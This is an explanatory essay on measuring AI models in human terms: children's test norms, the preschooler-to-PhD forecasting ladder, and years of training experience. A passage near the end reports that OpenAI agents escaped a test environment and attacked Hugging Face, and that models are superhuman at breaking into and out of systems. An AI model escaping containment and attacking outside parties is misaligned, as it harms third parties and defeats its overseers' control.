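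Testers also choose whether to let a model reason in writing before it answers. In the basket game at medium difficulty, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 24% to 96% when the instructions told it to think step by step. Worked examples often help children understand what to do, but they lowered some models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the easiest memory game fell from 97% to 47% when it was given one. Ye and colleagues suspect that models copied the example instead of looking at the new scene.

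Children can point to an answer or trace a line with a finger, but most models have to reply in words. Chen and colleagues thought this might hide some of the models' ability, so they made a version of BabyVision in which image generators draw the solution on the picture. The best of the three they tested got 18.3% right and solved none of the mazes. This result isn't directly comparable with those from the main test, but being able to draw clearly didn't make these systems good at the tasks.

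By July 2026, *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's launch page for its new model, had reported much higher scores on BabyVision. The models that earned these scores could use Python, a programming language, which lets a model crop and enlarge parts of a picture or compare them by calculation.

| Model | Score on BabyVision | Results from | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | January 2026 | no |
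| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | January 2026 | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | January 2026 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | July 2026 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | July 2026 | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | July 2026 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | July 2026 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | July 2026 | yes |

Adults average 94.1% on the same questions, and twelve-year-olds got about 90% on the short version. The two versions differ too much for a precise comparison, but read literally, the scores would take the best model from below age six to about twelve in half a year. The claim that leading AI models see worse than a toddler now needs qualification.

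It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better models and how much from using Python. Moonshot AI reports BabyVision scores only with Python, but it reports scores with and without Python for other picture tests. On ZeroBench, a very hard test, Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions, it added only about five points.

Whether the tool should count depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants a model to check technical drawings can give it Python, so the higher score is relevant. A researcher who wants to know whether a model sees as a child does would have to take the tool away, because six-year-olds solve the puzzles without writing image-processing code.

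### Above sixteen and below seven at once

The most detailed comparison with children's norms is ChildAgentEval, which Shen and colleagues published in May 2026. It gives an AI agent, a model that can click and type in a web browser, ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler scale for children. Three are verbal tasks, such as defining words and explaining social rules. Two are working memory tasks, such as repeating a row of digits. Three use block designs, picture groups and patterns to test what the researchers call fluid and visual reasoning. The last two measure how quickly the agent can match and search for symbols.

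The instructions tell the agent to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16. It starts each task at the difficulty set for that age, and the task ends after a certain number of failures in a row. The agent gets a picture of the page and a list of the visible buttons and labels, so it shouldn't lose points for clicking in the wrong place. Two people grade each open-ended answer without knowing which model wrote it or what age the model was told to be.

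The results are deviation scores, which Wechsler's formula converts to the IQ scale. For example, GPT-5.4's verbal score of +5.33 against the norms for seven-year-olds becomes 100 + 15 × 5.33 = 180.

| GPT-5.4's ability | Deviation score, age 7 | IQ scale, age 7 | IQ scale, age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | +5.33 | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | +5.33 | 180 | 167 |
| Fluid and visual reasoning | −2.00 | 70 | 52 |
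| Processing speed | −1.40 | 79 | 68 |
| Full scale | +2.07 | 131 | 103 |

About 98% of seven-year-olds would score above 70, and about 2% would get a full-scale score above 131. The figure of 180 is best read as a sign that GPT-5.4 was beyond the range in which the norms mean much, rather than as an exact score. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one child in 20 million would reach 180, and no test publisher has a norm group large enough to include such a child.

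GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the memory tasks at either age, but its memory score was lower when compared with sixteen-year-olds, because they remember more than seven-year-olds do. Its full-scale score fell for the same reason, although its share of all available points only fell from 53% to 52%.

A single mental age would hide how uneven GPT-5.4's results were. It recalled digits better than almost any teenager but did worse on blocks and patterns than nearly every seven-year-old. Its full-scale score, which averages these results, was 102 against the norms for thirteen-year-olds and 103 against those for sixteen-year-olds, so it could be called a teenager on that score alone.

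The gaps also differ from model to model. In the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 108 in fluid and visual reasoning compared with seven-year-olds, while GPT-5.4 scored 70. Most of the difference came from one task, choosing pictures that belong together, in which Gemini earned 82% of the points and GPT-5.4 earned 7%.

### Imitating an age is different from having one

Shen and colleagues designed ChildAgentEval to measure "cognitive age alignment", or how well an agent can imitate a child of a given age. This matters to them because a tutor for young children should explain things at their level. An agent that imitated an average child perfectly would score 100 on every ability at every age. GPT-5.4's score of 180 in working memory therefore counts as a failure, because the model repeated all the digits when it was supposed to forget some, as a seven-year-old would.

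This makes the results hard to use as evidence of what models can do. GPT-5.4's total score stayed nearly constant across ages, which suggests that it mostly ignored the instruction and answered as well as it could. If so, its scores are some evidence of its own abilities. Other models are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verbal score was 104 when it acted as a seven-year-old, 167 as a ten-year-old and 106 as a sixteen-year-old. It may have imitated some ages better than others, or a few stray errors may have ended a task early. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

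The researchers also tried to improve the imitation. They used recordings and writings of real children to derive limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning for each age group, and built these limits into the agents. The four commercial models' total scores then generally rose with the age they were imitating, and GPT-5.4's went from 41% of the points for the youngest group to 50% for the oldest. But its language was easier to make childlike than its memory, and for the youngest group, ages six to eight, its verbal score was still 158 and its memory score still 180.

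A more basic problem is that the norm tables weren't made for the team's own tasks, which no children took. Shen and colleagues argue that using official tables is standard practice, because psychologists don't recruit a new comparison group every time they test someone. That is true, but it works because each new child takes the same test as the norm group. Here even the way of answering differs, since a child doing the original Block Design task arranges real blocks by hand, while the agent picks numbered options on a screen. If seven-year-olds also found the web version harder than the original, GPT-5.4's score of 70 would be too low. Giving the web tasks to a few hundred children would settle this.

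Two of the four ability scores, speed and memory, are also questionable for reasons that better norms wouldn't fix. The speed score includes the time the model's servers take to respond, so faster hardware could raise it without making the model any better at the task. Ye and colleagues left response time out of KidGym for this reason and counted correct actions instead. They also point out that models can usually still access earlier text and images, so holding on to information isn't the hard part for them the way it is for children. Shen and colleagues tried to limit this by showing the digits on separate pages, but the models they tested still mostly got perfect scores. The scores of 180 for memory and 79 for speed may therefore be accurate but still be poor measures of the abilities they measure in children.

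The verbal and visual results are more informative because studies using other tests found a similar contrast. ConceptNet was better at vocabulary than at common sense, and LaMDA was closer to children on social questions than on cause and effect. On KidGym, models that could complete a picture of an animal scored close to chance when the picture was an abstract pattern. AI systems have tended to look oldest on tasks they can handle in words, and youngest when the answer depends on physical experience or on visual details that are hard to describe. A model's measured age therefore depends mainly on which ability the tester chooses, and the BabyVision scores from July suggest that performance can change within months even on an ability where models looked very young.

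## Where does the ladder from preschooler to PhD come from, and does it hold?

The best-known forecast based on human ages comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays on the near future of AI that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he likened three OpenAI models to children at successive stages of school, without giving them a children's test, and used the growth in training computation to predict the next stage. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

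In Aschenbrenner's account, GPT-2 (2019) was about as able as a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart high schooler. Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for more efficient algorithms, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected a similar increase by the end of 2027. Models had so far improved reliably with each order of magnitude, so he expected another jump as large as the one from preschooler to smart high schooler. He thought this would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field.

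### The evidence for each rung

The evidence for GPT-2 was mostly samples of its writing. The model wrote a partly coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, and the best of its ten attempts at a paragraph on the Civil War made some relevant points. But it could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were only just better than three sentences picked at random. GPT-3 could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic, write simple poems and marketing copy, and use an invented word in a sentence.

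The case for GPT-4 is stronger because it includes exam results. GPT-4 scored higher than the vast majority of high school students on the SAT, which American colleges use in admissions, and on Advanced Placement exams, which cover college-level material. It also wrote and debugged fairly complex programs.

These rungs don't all use the same standard. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-2's feats were "what would have been impressive for a preschooler", and he described GPT-3 in a similar way. For GPT-4, he relied on the scores of real high school students. A mental age is usually defined as the age at which a performance is typical. Hardly any four-year-old can write a paragraph about the Civil War, while many can count to five, so GPT-2 would have had a mental age well above four in writing and perhaps below four in counting.

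The choice of test matters at the top of the ladder too. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40% on MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions. The best models reached 50% by mid-2022. On that one comparison, AI had passed a PhD student before the release of GPT-4, the model Aschenbrenner places at the high school level.

The labels still work well enough as an ordinal scale, because GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and GPT-3 was better than GPT-2. But the forecast also depends on the size of the steps between labels.

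### From computation to years

Aschenbrenner took his figures for training computation from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Model | Operations used in training | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | about 2 orders of magnitude |
| GPT-4 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude |

He put the total increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms also allow developers to reach the same performance with less computation, and he estimated that they added another 1 to 2. Orders of magnitude are logarithms, so one can add them:

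Low estimate: 3.5 + 1 = 4.5

High estimate: 4 + 2 = 6

GPT-4 therefore had about 30,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2. The algorithmic part of this estimate is weaker because the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency gains.

Aschenbrenner expected 2 to 3 orders of magnitude from more computation and 1 to 3 from better algorithms by the end of 2027, or 3 to 6 in total, with a best guess of about 5. The trends he cited add up to one order of magnitude a year, which gives a little under 5 for the almost five years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. He described both jumps as taking four years, but the second looks as large as the first partly because it covers more time. At the low end of his range, the second jump would be only half to two-thirds as large as the first.

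He didn't give the rungs exact ages, but he remarked that AI was progressing at "roughly 3x the pace of child development". This fits an age of 4 for the preschooler and 17 for the smart high schooler, since 13 human years in four calendar years is 3.25 times a child's pace. The same ages give a rate per order of magnitude:

13 / 6 = 2.2 human years

13 / 4.5 = 2.9 human years

A second jump of 13 years takes the model from 17 to 30. With Aschenbrenner's full range of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, its age in 2027 could be from about 24 to 34.

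Test norms don't separate a seventeen-year-old from a thirty-year-old the way they separate a four-year-old from a seventeen-year-old. Average scores level off in the teens, so performing like a thirty-year-old may be no better than performing like a seventeen-year-old. Aschenbrenner's next rung is a PhD or an expert, which is a level of education rather than an age. Almost every preschooler becomes a teenager, but only a small, selected minority of teenagers earn a doctorate. The second step is therefore different in kind from the first, and the computing figures don't show that the two are equally long.

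Even on the lower part of the ladder, whether progress per order of magnitude sped up or slowed down depends on the age assumed for the elementary schooler. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, so that step was worth about 2 orders of magnitude, which leaves 2.5 to 4 for the step to GPT-4. If the elementary schooler is six, each order of magnitude added one human year on the way to GPT-3 and 2.8 to 4.4 on the way to GPT-4. If the child is ten, each added three years at first and 1.8 to 2.8 later.

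The calculation also leaves out what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", which means getting more out of an existing model by, for example, training it on human feedback, letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. METR, which tests AI models, found that the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of METR's tasks for AI agents. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later improvements raised this to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought such gains were roughly as large as those from computation and algorithms, but he didn't add them to the total because they were hard to put on the same scale. If they were worth another 2 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, each order of magnitude would correspond to only 1.6 to 2 human years.

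### Other people's ladders

Four days after Aschenbrenner published his essays, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke to about 200 people at Dartmouth College (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). She called GPT-3 "maybe toddler-level" and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and expected the next stage to be PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks". Asked when, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. At the launch of GPT-5 fourteen months later, Sam Altman rated both older models higher, comparing GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student.

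All three ladders include GPT-3 and GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner estimates are 2.5 to 4 orders of magnitude apart. The ages in brackets are only illustrative.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Human years gained | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | toddler (2) | smart high schooler (17) | 15 | 3.8 to 6 |
| Aschenbrenner | elementary schooler (8) | smart high schooler (17) | 9 | 2.3 to 3.6 |
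| Altman | high school student (17) | college student (21) | 4 | 1 to 1.6 |

Over the next five orders of magnitude, Altman's labels would add five to eight years and Murati's would add 19 to 30. The models and the computation are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the labels.

Part of the difference may come from which GPT-3 each person had in mind. Aschenbrenner specified the "clunky" original, not GPT-3.5, the improved version people knew from ChatGPT. Altman was describing what talking to GPT-3 "sort of felt" like, and a fluent conversation can make a model seem older than a counting test would.

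Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, matched the stages to years instead of models. In a podcast interview in late 2024 (Fridman, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said that AI was starting to reach PhD level, and had been at undergraduate level a year earlier and high school level the year before that. He acknowledged that people could "quibble with what tasks and for what". One of his examples was SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering problems, on which the best score had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months.

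Amodei used a similar ladder in early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*. He said that models had progressed through high school and college and were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", and that they were further along in programming. They had thus been starting on the PhD rung for more than a year, although they had improved enormously in that time. The ladder gives undergraduates their own rung but puts everyone from new graduate students to leading scientists on the next.

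Above that rung, Amodei stops comparing AI to one person and speaks of "a country of geniuses in a data center", or, as Fortune (2026) put it, 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The number of copies a company can run greatly affects what AI can accomplish, but adding copies isn't a further stage of development, because it doesn't make any single copy more mature.

### What "PhD level" means

A 2024 column in the student newspaper The Dartmouth objected that Murati's phrase apparently meant only that the next model would score higher on a test of 448 "Google-proof" multiple-choice questions. The description fits GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics that Aschenbrenner also used. He reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored about 60%, while people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected the next generation or two of models to catch up, and models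 passed 80% within a year.

The objection is fair in that picking the right answer on a multiple-choice test is a small part of what someone learns during a doctorate. Doctoral students also have to find a question worth asking and work on it for years, often after their first idea has failed. But the test is harder than the newspaper suggested. People with PhDs in other sciences barely beat chance on it, even after half an hour or more with Google. A model that scores 80% in all three subjects knows more than any one PhD holder is likely to, so "PhD level" understates how broad its knowledge is. The phrase also implies more research experience than the model has.

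The label is also a poor guide to how much a model has improved. A month before the GPT-5 launch, Elon Musk described his company's chatbot Grok as "better than PhD level in everything". When the BBC's AI correspondent tried GPT-5, he found it similar to using the older chatbot and "more like an evolution than revolution". Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails might well notice no difference between a model at college-student level and one at PhD level.

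### The PhD who became an intern

In October 2025, less than three months after presenting GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert, Altman announced that OpenAI wanted to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). This order would be odd for a person, because people usually do internships before they finish a doctorate. It makes sense if "PhD" describes the questions a model can answer and "intern" describes the work people can leave to it.

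OpenAI declared the goal met in September 2026 "according to our measurements". Its criterion, supervised research tasks of up to a few days, is more informative than "PhD-level" because it specifies a kind of work and a rough length. But it doesn't include a success rate. A manager would treat a system that completes one in five of the longer tasks very differently from one that completes nine in ten, yet both could meet the criterion.

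OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents produced. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained more carefully that the figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

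Other details in OpenAI's account fit the label "intern" quite well. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing capacity had also grown a lot, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

*RSP Evaluations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports an internal survey of 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Compared with senior researchers, one of its main weaknesses was managing its own work on week-long tasks. The group was small, but its members presumably knew both the model and what junior colleagues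 do. Their answers suggest that a model can do much of an entry-level researcher's work before it can replace one.

### What the critics objected to

The day after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with *AGI by 2027?*. He particularly criticized a chart with effective compute on the left axis and school stages on the right. He called the numbers and the connection between them arbitrary, "verging on make-believe", and wrote that every data point was imaginary.

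This criticism is too harsh on the left-hand axis. Researchers can estimate training computation from a model's size and the amount of training data, even if the estimate for GPT-4 spans a factor of five. The right-hand axis deserves it, because Aschenbrenner spaced the labels by judgement alone. He could have moved "elementary schooler" up or down by half an order of magnitude without contradicting any of his evidence.

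Marcus also denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high schooler. He said it did some things better and some worse, but very few reliably. He wouldn't have hired it, even with a robot body, as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant or grocery store. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) called the comparison the first of several "leaps of faith" in Aschenbrenner's argument. He pointed out that few teenagers can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but hardly any would invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue for thickening pizza sauce. If models were as capable as high schoolers, he argued, they would already be doing many more of the jobs high schoolers do.

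Aschenbrenner had a partial answer to this. He admitted that GPT-4 was uneven but believed that the "raw intelligence" was mostly there, hidden by obvious limitations. GPT-4 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and mostly answered without thinking first. He compared it to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any of the company's documents.

This answer is dangerous because it lets people blame any failure on hobbling and keep the label. But Aschenbrenner named particular limitations, so others could check whether removing them helped, and it often did. For example, GPT-4o did far better on KidGym's basket game when told to think step by step. Some weaknesses have been harder to fix, especially in vision. In 2026, GPT-5.4 still scored far below the average seven-year-old on blocks and patterns.

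A deeper objection is that the models on the ladder don't learn as children do. A preschooler is already very good at learning and picks up new words, games and social rules every week, usually without prepared lessons. GPT-2 acquired no lasting knowledge after its training ended, and its successor was a separate model that OpenAI trained with far more computation. The ladder therefore shows a series of products, not the development of one individual. Its pace depends on how much companies spend on the next model and could slow sharply if they stopped.

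Defenders can reply that the labels were only a rough illustration of a real trend. Aschenbrenner himself called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed". The figures on computation and test scores do not depend on the labels, and they showed that models were improving very quickly.

That is a good defence of his account of the past, but his forecast depends on the labels. Without them, he can conclude only that the models of 2027 will have about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute and will do much better on tests. To predict an automated researcher, he also needs to know how much ability that growth adds and how much the job requires. Aschenbrenner deals with both by treating the jump from preschooler to high schooler as a fixed distance that models will cover again. This requires an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal gains in ability, but his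 evidence supports only an ordinal scale, which ranks models without measuring the distance between them.

### The forecast in late 2026

With about a year left until his deadline, Aschenbrenner looks largely right about the pace. AI models have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Chatbots have become agents that can work for hours, as he expected, and he also anticipated one of the main causes. In 2024 he estimated that models could reason coherently for the equivalent of only a few minutes of human thought, and suggested that modest extra training in planning and correcting errors might extend this greatly. Three months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

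His critics did worse on this point. Kannegieter wrote in 2024 that language models can't reason, citing a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. A model that proves an open conjecture can reason in any sense that matters for research. Kannegieter was right that models make things up, and they still do. But in mathematics a computer can check every step of a proof, so even a model that often makes mistakes can produce a reliable result. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like theirs would be automated by 2060, whereas OpenAI now aims to automate such work by March 2028.

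That target is three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline, and his central claim remains unresolved. OpenAI calls what it has built an intern, and its agents still depend on people to decide what to work on.

Even if an automated researcher arrives on time, this will be weak evidence for the ladder. Murati's and Altman's labels imply very different rates of ageing, yet anyone who used either set of labels in 2024 could also have predicted PhD-level models within a few years. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that computation would keep growing and that models would keep gaining new abilities from it, but neither prediction depends on comparing models to people at different stages of education.

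Proving famous conjectures also has no obvious place on the ladder. Most people with a PhD in mathematics never prove one, so "PhD" is too low a label for this ability. The same label is too high for other abilities, since some of the strongest models of early 2026 lost track of a line in a tangle that a six-year-old could follow. The ladder assumes that a model on a high rung has mastered everything below it, but models don't have to learn skills in the order that children do. Schools teach counting before algebra because children need to count to do algebra.

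The rungs also don't cover how a model behaves, and a model described as an intern can pose risks that employers don't usually have to plan for with a human one. Kahn reported that on the day OpenAI announced its automated research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Pachocki described modern AI as "grown more than designed" and warned against assuming that it follows human principles by default. He also noted that models were already superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. A few weeks earlier, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

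## What would years of experience mean for an AI model?

Job titles like "intern" and "senior" imply years of experience, and some people assign AI a number of years directly. In his 2021 essay *Superhistory, not Superintelligence*, the writer Venkatesh Rao suggested thinking about AI in terms of time instead of intelligence. His unit is the human-equivalent year, the amount of experience a person could take in over a year. By this measure, a model trained on a thousand years' worth of text would be a thousand years old.

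Rao's main example is chess. In 2013 Magnus Carlsen beat the world champion, Viswanathan Anand, who was 21 years older and had far more experience. But Carlsen had grown up practising against chess programs, and Rao thought he had absorbed hundreds of years of experience from them. Rao suggested that Carlsen was "really 200 years old" and that whoever beat him would be 2,000.

Later in the essay Rao admitted that he had made up these numbers for effect, and that it wasn't clear what being 200 years old in this sense would mean. The productivity company Forte Labs retold the story without the admission. Better numbers wouldn't fix the example, because many other young players practised against the same programs and should have been about 200 years old too, but they didn't become world champion.

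### Counting the years in a training set

One can calculate a language model's years of experience as the time a person would need to read its training text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that reading the text used to train the largest models would take a person 170,000 years, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. In *Model Distillation*, the data scientist Tho Le (2025) gives the assumptions behind this figure. The model trains on 10¹³ tokens, which are pieces of text averaging three-quarters of a word, and the person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

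Words in the training text: 10¹³ × 0.75 = 7.5 × 10¹²

Words read per day: 250 × 60 × 8 = 120,000

Days needed: 7.5 × 10¹² / 120,000 = 62.5 million

Years needed: 62.5 million / 365 = about 171,000

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on what counts as a year. Someone who read around the clock would finish in a third of the time. Repetition matters even more. The internet contains thousands of versions of the same news story or recipe, and a person who had read fifty of them would learn little from the next.

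Rao wanted to discount repetition. He guessed that 100 years of life contain about 20 years of new experience. He also reckoned that the million person-years lived in a stable town of 10,000 people over a century come to only about 230 after discounting, because everyone lives in much the same way. He was writing about lives, not text, but applying his two discounts to the training set shows how much the estimate of a model's experience depends on them.

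| How one counts the same 7.5 × 10¹² words | Years |
|---|---|
| Reading eight hours a day | 171,000 |
| Reading 24 hours a day | 57,000 |
| Eight hours a day, with Rao's discount for a long life | 34,000 |
| Eight hours a day, with Rao's discount for a town | 39 |

A model could therefore have the reading experience of an ancient civilisation or of a middle-aged person. Better measurements of repetition would narrow this range, but one would still have to decide how much each repeat should count. The value of repetition in training varies between systems. Small language models often improve when they go through the same text several times. But OpenAI found that reusing data hurt its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five. Early in training, using each piece of game data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the system from learning to play competently.

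### Why a high number can count against a model

OpenAI Five also provides good evidence that years of input don't measure ability. It played 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months, while its developers kept changing the network and the rules of the game. They then trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Rerun took about 20% of the resources and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. If its playing time fell in the same proportion, Rerun had about 9,000 years of experience, compared with OpenAI Five's 45,000.

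Years are more informative within a single training run, where the learner and the method of practice stay much the same and more practice usually helps. For example, OpenAI Five had played for about 10,000 years when it lost to professionals in August 2018, and OpenAI reported that the final version beat that earlier one in 99.9% of games.

The system learned far more slowly than people do, though. Its 45,000 years are about 394 million hours, or 33,000 times Brockman's figure of 12,000 hours for turning professional and 20,000 times the 20,000 hours that PCGamesInsider reported. Its task was also easier in some ways. It received the game's state as numbers, so it never had to learn to see the screen, and it played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

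This comparison should arguably also count the years a new human player has already spent learning to see, plan and play other games, since OpenAI Five started from nothing. Twenty years of waking life add about 117,000 hours to the human total, and even then OpenAI Five needed about 3,000 times as much experience. The calculation still leaves out the ways evolution prepared the human brain, which nobody knows how to convert into hours.

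Slow learning may not matter much to a company, since it pays for the training once and can then copy the result as often as it likes. It matters more in work such as accounting, where experience is scarce. A company closes its books only twelve times a year, while a computer can play thousands of games at once.

### Giving a model a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly research competition that began in 2023, limits models to roughly as much language as a child hears. According to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million words and also set up a 10-million-word category, which is about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The call for the latest round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), kept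 the 100-million-word limit and added a category for models that learn several languages.

A child would need between 1.1 and 3.75 million years to hear the 7.5 × 10¹² words in LeCun's example. Yet in the first BabyLM round, the winning models outscored Meta's Llama 2 on the competition's own tests after training on less than one ten-thousandth as much text. Llama 2 had trained on trillions of words. The winning models did have an advantage over children, because they could go through their text any number of times.

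The small models come fairly close to people on common grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from several rounds and related studies. The main test presents two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. The best model was right 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults are right about 90% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

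Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. One trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions, and did barely better than chance on how to form questions. Several studies suggest that by the age of five, children process grammar much as adults do. Bazin and colleagues estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by then, whereas the organisers' figures would give 10 to 35 million. The child's side of the comparison is therefore quite uncertain too.

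The models' scores also show why one can't infer a model's developmental age from the amount of input it received. Ten times as many words raised the best score by only five points, while the same increase in a child's input could be the difference between a toddler and a teenager.

Training on the same text more than once complicates the count further. Since 2025 the rules have limited models in the largest text-only category to a billion words including repeats, which allows ten passes through 100 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that dozens or hundreds of repetitions would be unrealistic for a child. Bazin and colleagues object that even ten give the model an advantage, because a child hears each sentence once. If every pass counts as new listening, a model in this category has between 143 and 500 years of experience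 instead of one childhood.

Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same grammar score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. We wouldn't expect a toddler to learn to talk as well from an encyclopedia as from conversation, so this suggests that models and children learn in different ways. The grammar test may also be too coarse to detect what the conversations taught.

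### Words or pictures?

LeCun gave his reading-time figure to argue that models are trained on very little data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to more than 10¹⁵ bytes. The model's 10¹³ tokens take up two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received about 50 times as much data. But a four-year-old has heard only 8 to 28 million words, and the model's training data contains at least 250,000 times as many.

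The comparison has also changed over time. In 2026 LeCun estimated that all the text on the internet came to about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, and said that a four-year-old had taken in about the same amount through vision, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Two years earlier, the comparison had put the child ahead by a factor of 50. Most of the change comes from different assumptions. The new figure for the child implies that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second instead of 20.

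LeCun claims that text carries too little information to teach a system how the physical world works. The models' early trouble with BabyVision and block patterns fits this claim. But the number of bytes is weak evidence for it, because most of what reaches the eye is almost the same from one moment to the next. LeCun accepts that visual data is redundant and argues that redundancy helps a system learn. Still, children blind from birth receive none of this data, and they learn to talk, reason and do mathematics. So human intelligence in general can't require a huge amount of visual input, though the skills that depend on seeing may well require it.

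### Do years of experience predict how well people work?

Counting years would make more sense for AI if it worked well for people. Employers often ask for a certain number of years of experience, but the evidence that this helps them find better workers is weak. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, experience before hiring had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance, 0.11 with performance in training, and 0 with whether people later left the job.

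A correlation of 0.06 is tiny. If experience and performance both follow bell curves, the more experienced of two random workers will be the better performer about 52% of the time. Experience in similar tasks, jobs or occupations was hardly a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.07. Prior experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, which suggests it gives them a head start that others soon make up. That finding comes from only a few studies.

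Among people whom employers consider suitable, extra years of experience do little to predict who will do best. But the studies mostly cover people who got the job, and employers who hire someone with little experience usually do so because the person is good in other ways. This makes experience look less important than it would be among all applicants. The results therefore don't imply that a hospital could hire surgeons without training.

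Older research found stronger correlations between experience and job performance. In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported a correlation of 0.18 for years of job experience. The assessment company Hudson Solutions notes that, according to later work by Paul Sackett and colleagues, the statistical corrections behind many such estimates were too generous. An earlier meta-analysis by Miguel Quiñones, Kevin Ford and Mark Teachout (1995), which also covered time in the current job, found an average correlation of 0.27. At that strength, the more experienced of two workers would do better about 59% of the time. Part of the correlation may arise because weak workers leave or lose their jobs, so those who have stayed for ten years are a selected group.

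If the difference between the two kinds of experience is real, a likely reason is that much of what people learn at work applies only to that workplace. An accountant learns which supplier sends invoices late, which manager wants to hear about small errors, and why last year's figures have an odd gap in March. Accountants also see how their own decisions turn out. One who wrongly approves a payment may spend the next month trying to get the money back, and will check more carefully after that.

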